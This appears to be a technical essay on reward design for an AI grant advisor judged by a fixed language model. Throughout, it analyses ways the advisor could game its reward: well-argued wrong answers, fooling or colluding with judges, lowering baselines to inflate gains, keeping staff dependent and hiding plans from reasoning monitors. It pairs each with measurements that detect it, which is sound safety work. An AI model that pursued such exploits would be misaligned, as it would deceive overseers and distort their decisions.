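The advisor writes 12,800 explanations in a single training pass, eight for each of 1,600 past grants. Staff cannot read them all, so a language model acts as the judge. It comes from a different developer than the advisor's, stays fixed during training, and records its own forecast before it reads the advice. It also picks five claims from each explanation and checks whether the application supports them.

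### Adding the explanation reward or making it conditional

Let a be 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and let e be the share of the five claims that the application supports. An empty explanation scores 0. The foundation could add the two terms, or pay for the explanation only when the prediction is right:

additive reward = a + 0.3e

conditional reward = a × (1 + 0.3e)

The table shows scores for three outputs about a project that missed its goal. For comparison, the last column gives the change in the judge's log score if the judge's estimate of the chance of failure moves from 50% to 55%, 20% and 80% respectively.

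| Output | e | Additive | Conditional | Change in judge's log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, empty reasons | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Wrong answer, persuasive reasons | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.92 |
| Right answer, useful reasons | 0.8 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 0.47 |

The wrong answer has the best explanation score because every claim in it is true. It just leaves out the fact that matters.

Both rules rank the three outputs in the same order, but they can favour different strategies. Suppose the advisor can put its effort into checking the budget, which makes it right 70% of the time with an average e of 0.4, or into collecting supportive facts, which makes it right 60% of the time with an average e of 0.8. The additive rule gives a higher reward for collecting facts (0.84 versus 0.82), while the conditional rule gives a higher reward for checking the budget (0.78 versus 0.74).

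Lowering the weight below 0.3 may not fix the additive rule. Training that compares several attempts at a problem often divides the differences in reward by the standard deviation of the rewards. If every attempt is wrong, the rewards differ only in 0.3e, and the division cancels the 0.3. The advisor then learns to be persuasive as fast with a weight of 0.01 as with 0.3. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) traced training collapses to this division in a system that added a prediction bonus to its main reward.

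Experiments on other kinds of reward favour the conditional rule. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that a model often concentrates on the easier of two rewards whatever their weights, and that giving the easier reward only after success on the harder one worked better than reweighting. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) describes a medical search agent that at first received a small reward for correct formatting even when its answer was wrong. Its formatting steadily improved, while its accuracy fluctuated without a clear trend. Its developers then gave 1.0 for a right answer in the right format, 0.8 for a right answer in the wrong format and nothing for a wrong answer, after which both improved. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's guide, Verma (2026) also recommends making a combined reward depend on correctness once a model starts to exploit it.

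The closest experiment to rewarding good reasons is in *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026). They trained a model to fix faulty programs, multiplying its reward for passing the tests by a second model's estimate of the probability that a person had written the fix. Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and the fixes stayed as small as human ones. A model rewarded only for passing the tests learned to rewrite whole programs.

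A pure product would be risky for the grant advisor, because a right answer with empty reasons would earn 0, the same as a wrong answer. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) similarly warns that a correct but slow program can get the same reward as a failed one. Keeping the 1 in the conditional rule avoids this problem.

The larger weakness is that a model can be right by luck. It rarely guesses the answer to a hard mathematics problem, but it can guess a yes-or-no result correctly half the time. On an application with even chances, one-sided reasons with an e of 1 add 0.15 to the expected conditional reward. Under the log score, moving the judge away from an accurate 50% would lower the advisor's average score.

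The foundation therefore has the advisor state a probability, and rewards it with the log score of that forecast plus the change in the judge's log score. If the application fails to support any of the five claims, the advisor gets no credit for an improvement in the judge's score but is still penalized for a decline. Including the advisor's own score discourages exaggeration, which would otherwise raise its reward if a cautious judge moved only halfway towards each forecast.

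### Applications whose results nobody learns

When it is unknown whether the advisor's answer on an application is correct, neither the conditional rule nor the judge's log score gives a reward. The additive rule could still give a reward of 0.3e, but it would train the advisor only to sound well supported on these applications, which make up four fifths of each year's total.

Training on past grants avoids the gap at first, because their results are known. The gap appears when the foundation retrains the advisor on new decisions, since staff never learn how a refused project would have turned out. If the foundation scores unknown results as zero, an advisor that gives a project a 40% chance of success gets no accuracy reward for recommending refusal. Its expected accuracy reward is 0.4 if it recommends the project and staff fund it, so it would learn to recommend weak projects.

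Leaving unknown cases out of training removes that incentive but gives the advisor no reason to explain refusals well. The foundation can check for poorly explained refusals by comparing e on funded and refused applications. It can also ask experienced staff to judge a sample of refused applications and use their verdicts as provisional answers. The staff must not see the advice first, or the advisor would earn its reward by persuading them.

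A lottery would provide real results for applications that would otherwise be turned down. If the foundation gave 40 of its 500 grants at random to applications just below the funding cutoff, about 32 would have a clear result, enough to estimate the success rate of such applications to within about 17 percentage points. Those results are too few to train on, but they could reveal that staff and the advisor are turning down many good projects.

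### What people check and what training never uses

Staff repeat the judge's work on 5% of the explanations without seeing its scores. That is 640 explanations per pass, or about 107 hours at ten minutes each. An experiment in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) shows that choosing all of them at random would be a mistake.

In one experiment, small models were trained to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with other models as judges. One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The trained model then refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had previously been able to name, although it retained most of that knowledge. Its overall accuracy and refusal rate looked normal. Reversing the verdicts on those 12 of the 750 training answers could determine whether the model refused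 these questions. A majority vote of five judges did not help because the judges were prone to the same error.

A random 5% check would have had a 54% chance of missing all twelve verdicts. A grant judge might have a similar doubt about first-time applicants, so the foundation checks 320 explanations at random and 20 from each of 16 kinds of application.

It also keeps the cases used to tune the judge separate from those used to check it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a judge that agreed with people on 80% of the small set used to tune it but on only 51.9% of the full set.

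Three tests stay out of training altogether:

- The 400 most recent results show whether the advisor's forecasts are really improving.
- A model that never supplies any reward scores a sample of the explanations.
- Staff assess files containing planted errors, and later assess new files without the advisor.

### Gains that start from a lowered baseline

Suppose a reader scores 50% before advice and 65% after it, a gain of 15 points. An advisor that pushed the first score down to 40% would show a gain of 25 points without improving the final score. Dividing the gain by the room for improvement, as Macina and colleagues did for their tutor, reduces this distortion, but the reward still rises from 0.30 to 0.42.

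An advisor could lower the baseline score by confusing readers before the first test or choosing harder questions for it. So far this concern rests on an argument about incentives. *Timely Information from Prediction Markets* (2020) notes that, in theory, traders who believe the others are rational report truthfully if each can report only once. *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets* (Ghoneim and Williamson, 2012) shows that truthful reporting otherwise needs conditions that real markets rarely meet. An advisor that influences the baseline and is then rewarded for the improvement in effect gets a second report without being penalized for it.

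The sign is a falling first score with no rise in the final score. The first score can also fall without the advisor doing anything, if staff rush their first estimates because they know advice is coming. In the grant design, staff record an estimate before seeing the advice, and on a random 10% of files no advice appears and that estimate stands. This gives them a reason to take every first estimate seriously. Comparing final scores with those of a group that has never used the advisor is safer still, because the advisor cannot affect that group.

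*StudentBench* (2026), which compared AI and human tutors for a US graduate admissions exam, took similar precautions. Tutors saw students' mistakes on the first test but did not see the final test, and the researchers excluded sessions with signs of low effort. Scores should also be compared with chance. In an audit of an AI tutor, *The learner who does not learn* (2026) reports a score of 0.37 for one kind of teaching decision, only 0.13 above what random choices would score.

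### Readers who stay dependent

An advisor rewarded for improving decisions can also receive less if its explanations teach people to decide well without it. If a staff member gets 60% of files right alone and 85% with advice, the advisor receives 25 points per file. If its explanations raised the staff member's accuracy alone to 75%, and accuracy with advice stayed at 85%, it would receive only 10. The fixed judge in the grant design never learns, so this incentive against teaching would appear only if the foundation rewarded the advisor for its effect on staff.

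The claim that an advisor would learn to keep people dependent rests only on argument. Two further studies conflict, as the earlier ones did, on whether people lose skill when they use AI. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people did better at a board game with AI help but had no reliable advantage once it was gone. Those who did best with help tended to do worse without it (correlation −0.31). In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), access to AI while studying raised test scores by 7.2 points, and a smaller gain remained a week later. Some of the immediate gain may have come from students who broke the rules by using AI in the first test.

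Staff may be growing dependent on the advisor if their unaided scores fall relative to a comparison group. Trattner warns that the immediate drop in scores when a tool is removed does not by itself measure dependence. If an advisor improves so that its users score 91% instead of 86%, that drop grows by 5 points even though nobody has lost any skill. To remove the advisor's incentive to keep staff dependent, the foundation can measure improvement from a baseline taken before they first use it, so that teaching them no longer reduces its reward.

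Good advice can erode skill even if the advisor has no incentive to cause this. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation that chooses how much checking practice to pay for. A better automatic checker raises the share of errors the organisation detects from 86.8% to 99.3%, so practice seems less worthwhile and the organisation stops paying for it. When the checker first fails, staff detect only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% in the organisation with the worse checker. These figures are model results, not measurements.

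Gan and Gan propose setting a minimum level of skill and testing for it. US rules already require reactor operators to work a minimum number of shifts each quarter, and airline pilots to make three take-offs and landings every 90 days. The minimum must allow for retraining time. In Gan and Gan's example, an organisation that loses 10% of its skill each period and needs four periods to train people must start with 1.37 times the skill it requires. For the foundation, the 10% of files without advice provide some regular practice as well as a test.

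### Graders that share the advisor's mistakes

A grader built from the same model as the advisor could favour the advisor's style, or the two could develop a private code. Evidence of favouritism is mixed. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. *BAITBENCH* (2026) asked judges whether AI agents had cheated and found no significant leniency towards their own families. *Preference Leakage* (2025) reports that a judge can also overrate a model trained on text from a model related to the judge. A developer therefore needs to know who built the advisor and where its training data came from.

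In experiments, models trained to communicate with each other have developed private codes. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020), one model described pictures in fluent, accurate sentences, but the model trained with it picked out the right picture much more often than people did. *Calibrate your listeners!* (2021) exposed a similar code by testing the speaker on a listener it had not trained with. Keeping the listener fixed largely prevents such codes, according to *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025), though a speaker can still exploit the listener's quirks. Deliberate collusion between an advisor and its grader would go further, but so far it is only hypothesized.

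A more common problem is that the advisor finds errors that fool judges in general. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) trained a model on its own judgments of its answers to school mathematics problems. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Judges from other model families were fooled too, and even a panel of three families whose verdict had to be unanimous accepted 55% of the wrong answers. Zhou had limited the model's written reasoning to keep accuracy low. When the model could reason at length, the gap between acceptance and accuracy was only about 9 to 13 points.

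In Wang (2026), *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, the judge's quality seemed to matter more than whether it was related to the model being trained. The table gives results for a small Qwen model after 150 training steps.

| Judge | Answers accepted | Answers actually right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 3 billion parameters | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% |
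| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

The clearest sign of this failure is that acceptance rises while accuracy on unseen cases does not. The developer can see this only if some answers were kept out of training, like the foundation's 400 recent results.

In Zhou's experiment, making the judge commit to its own answer first cut its acceptance of wrong answers from 72% to 1%. The grant judge also makes its forecast first, but this will help less because two bad forecasts of a yes-or-no result often agree, while two independent mistakes on a mathematics problem rarely produce the same number.

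### Reasons that are too simple or too long

Suppose the advisor tells staff that organisations with two years of accounts meet their goals and newer ones do not. The rule is right for 90 of 100 applications and wrong for the other 10, which come from new organisations with experienced partners. Staff who follow it will find the explanation easy to read and score 90%, but they will get every exception wrong. Scoring the exceptions separately reveals the error, and giving them more weight in training reduces the reward for oversimplifying.

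Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that human feedback could encourage confident summaries that are easy to skim. Tired people may approve fluent reasons without checking them, and training will favour such summaries if a developer counts those approvals as success. This is a prediction, but a related form of gaming has occurred. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports that an automatic optimiser exploited a judge's preference for certain keywords by wrapping every rationale in empty boilerplate containing them.

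Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, and planting known errors to see whether people catch them. They acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could misuse.

Longer explanations have a cost too, because somebody has to read them. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, measure an advisor's value as

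share of decisions corrected − cost per disagreement × share of decisions where the advisor disagrees,

with the cost expressed as a fraction of the harm from one wrong decision. If the grant advisor disagrees with staff on 30 of 100 files and corrects a net 6, it adds 3 points of value when each disagreement costs a tenth of a wrong decision. When each costs a quarter, it loses 1.5 points. Speaking up on only the 12 files where it has the strongest case, and correcting 5, would turn that loss into a gain of 2.

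Wolczynski and colleagues tested advisors that stay silent when advice isn't worth the effort it demands. These advisors reliably added value, but the tests used only simulated users. Real users do get tired of approving an AI's actions. For the foundation, silence on minor disagreements is a better way to save reading time than shortening the reasons, because staff still get the full argument when it matters.

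### What to measure for each scheme

| Reward scheme | Characteristic failure | Measurement that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only scoring | Reasons that do not affect the answer | Change in the answer when the reasoning stops early |
| Paying for the judge's improved forecast | A true belief with a misdescribed source | Sources cited, compared with a log of sources opened |
| Evidence market | Payment for duplicate or irrelevant evidence | Share of paid items that human auditors reject |
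| Self-resolving market | Agreement on a false answer | Accuracy on questions whose answers later emerge |
| Market making | False arguments that outlast their refutations | Accuracy on questions with known answers |
| Opposed advocates | Silence about evidence that helps neither side | Documents opened but never shown to the judge |
| Debate | Spurious objections that win | Share of right answers the judge rejects |
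| Process supervision | Steps written to please the scorer | Scores from a scorer not used in training |
| Prover-verifier game | Lower accuracy | Accuracy compared with training on answers alone |
| Separate translator | More convincing wrong answers | Wrong answers people reject before and after rewriting |
| Student-based reward | Answer leakage | Score on new questions with the explanation hidden |
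| Learning the prior | Plausible notes that fit only the old data | People's accuracy on new kinds of case |
| Predicting answers to altered questions | Explanations that would fit any competent model | Gain beyond that from another model's explanation |
| Penalties for bad reasoning | Concealed plans | Cheating in actions that the reasoning never mentions |
| Matching behaviour to stated rules | Simple rules that give worse advice | Accuracy of the advice before and after training |
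| Human approval | Persuasion | Share of wrong answers people accept |
| Delayed tests on people | Struggling people who drop out | Return rates in each group |
| Additive explanation reward | Well-argued wrong answers | Explanation scores of wrong answers during training |
| Conditional explanation reward | Poor reasons where results are unknown | Explanation scores with and without known results |
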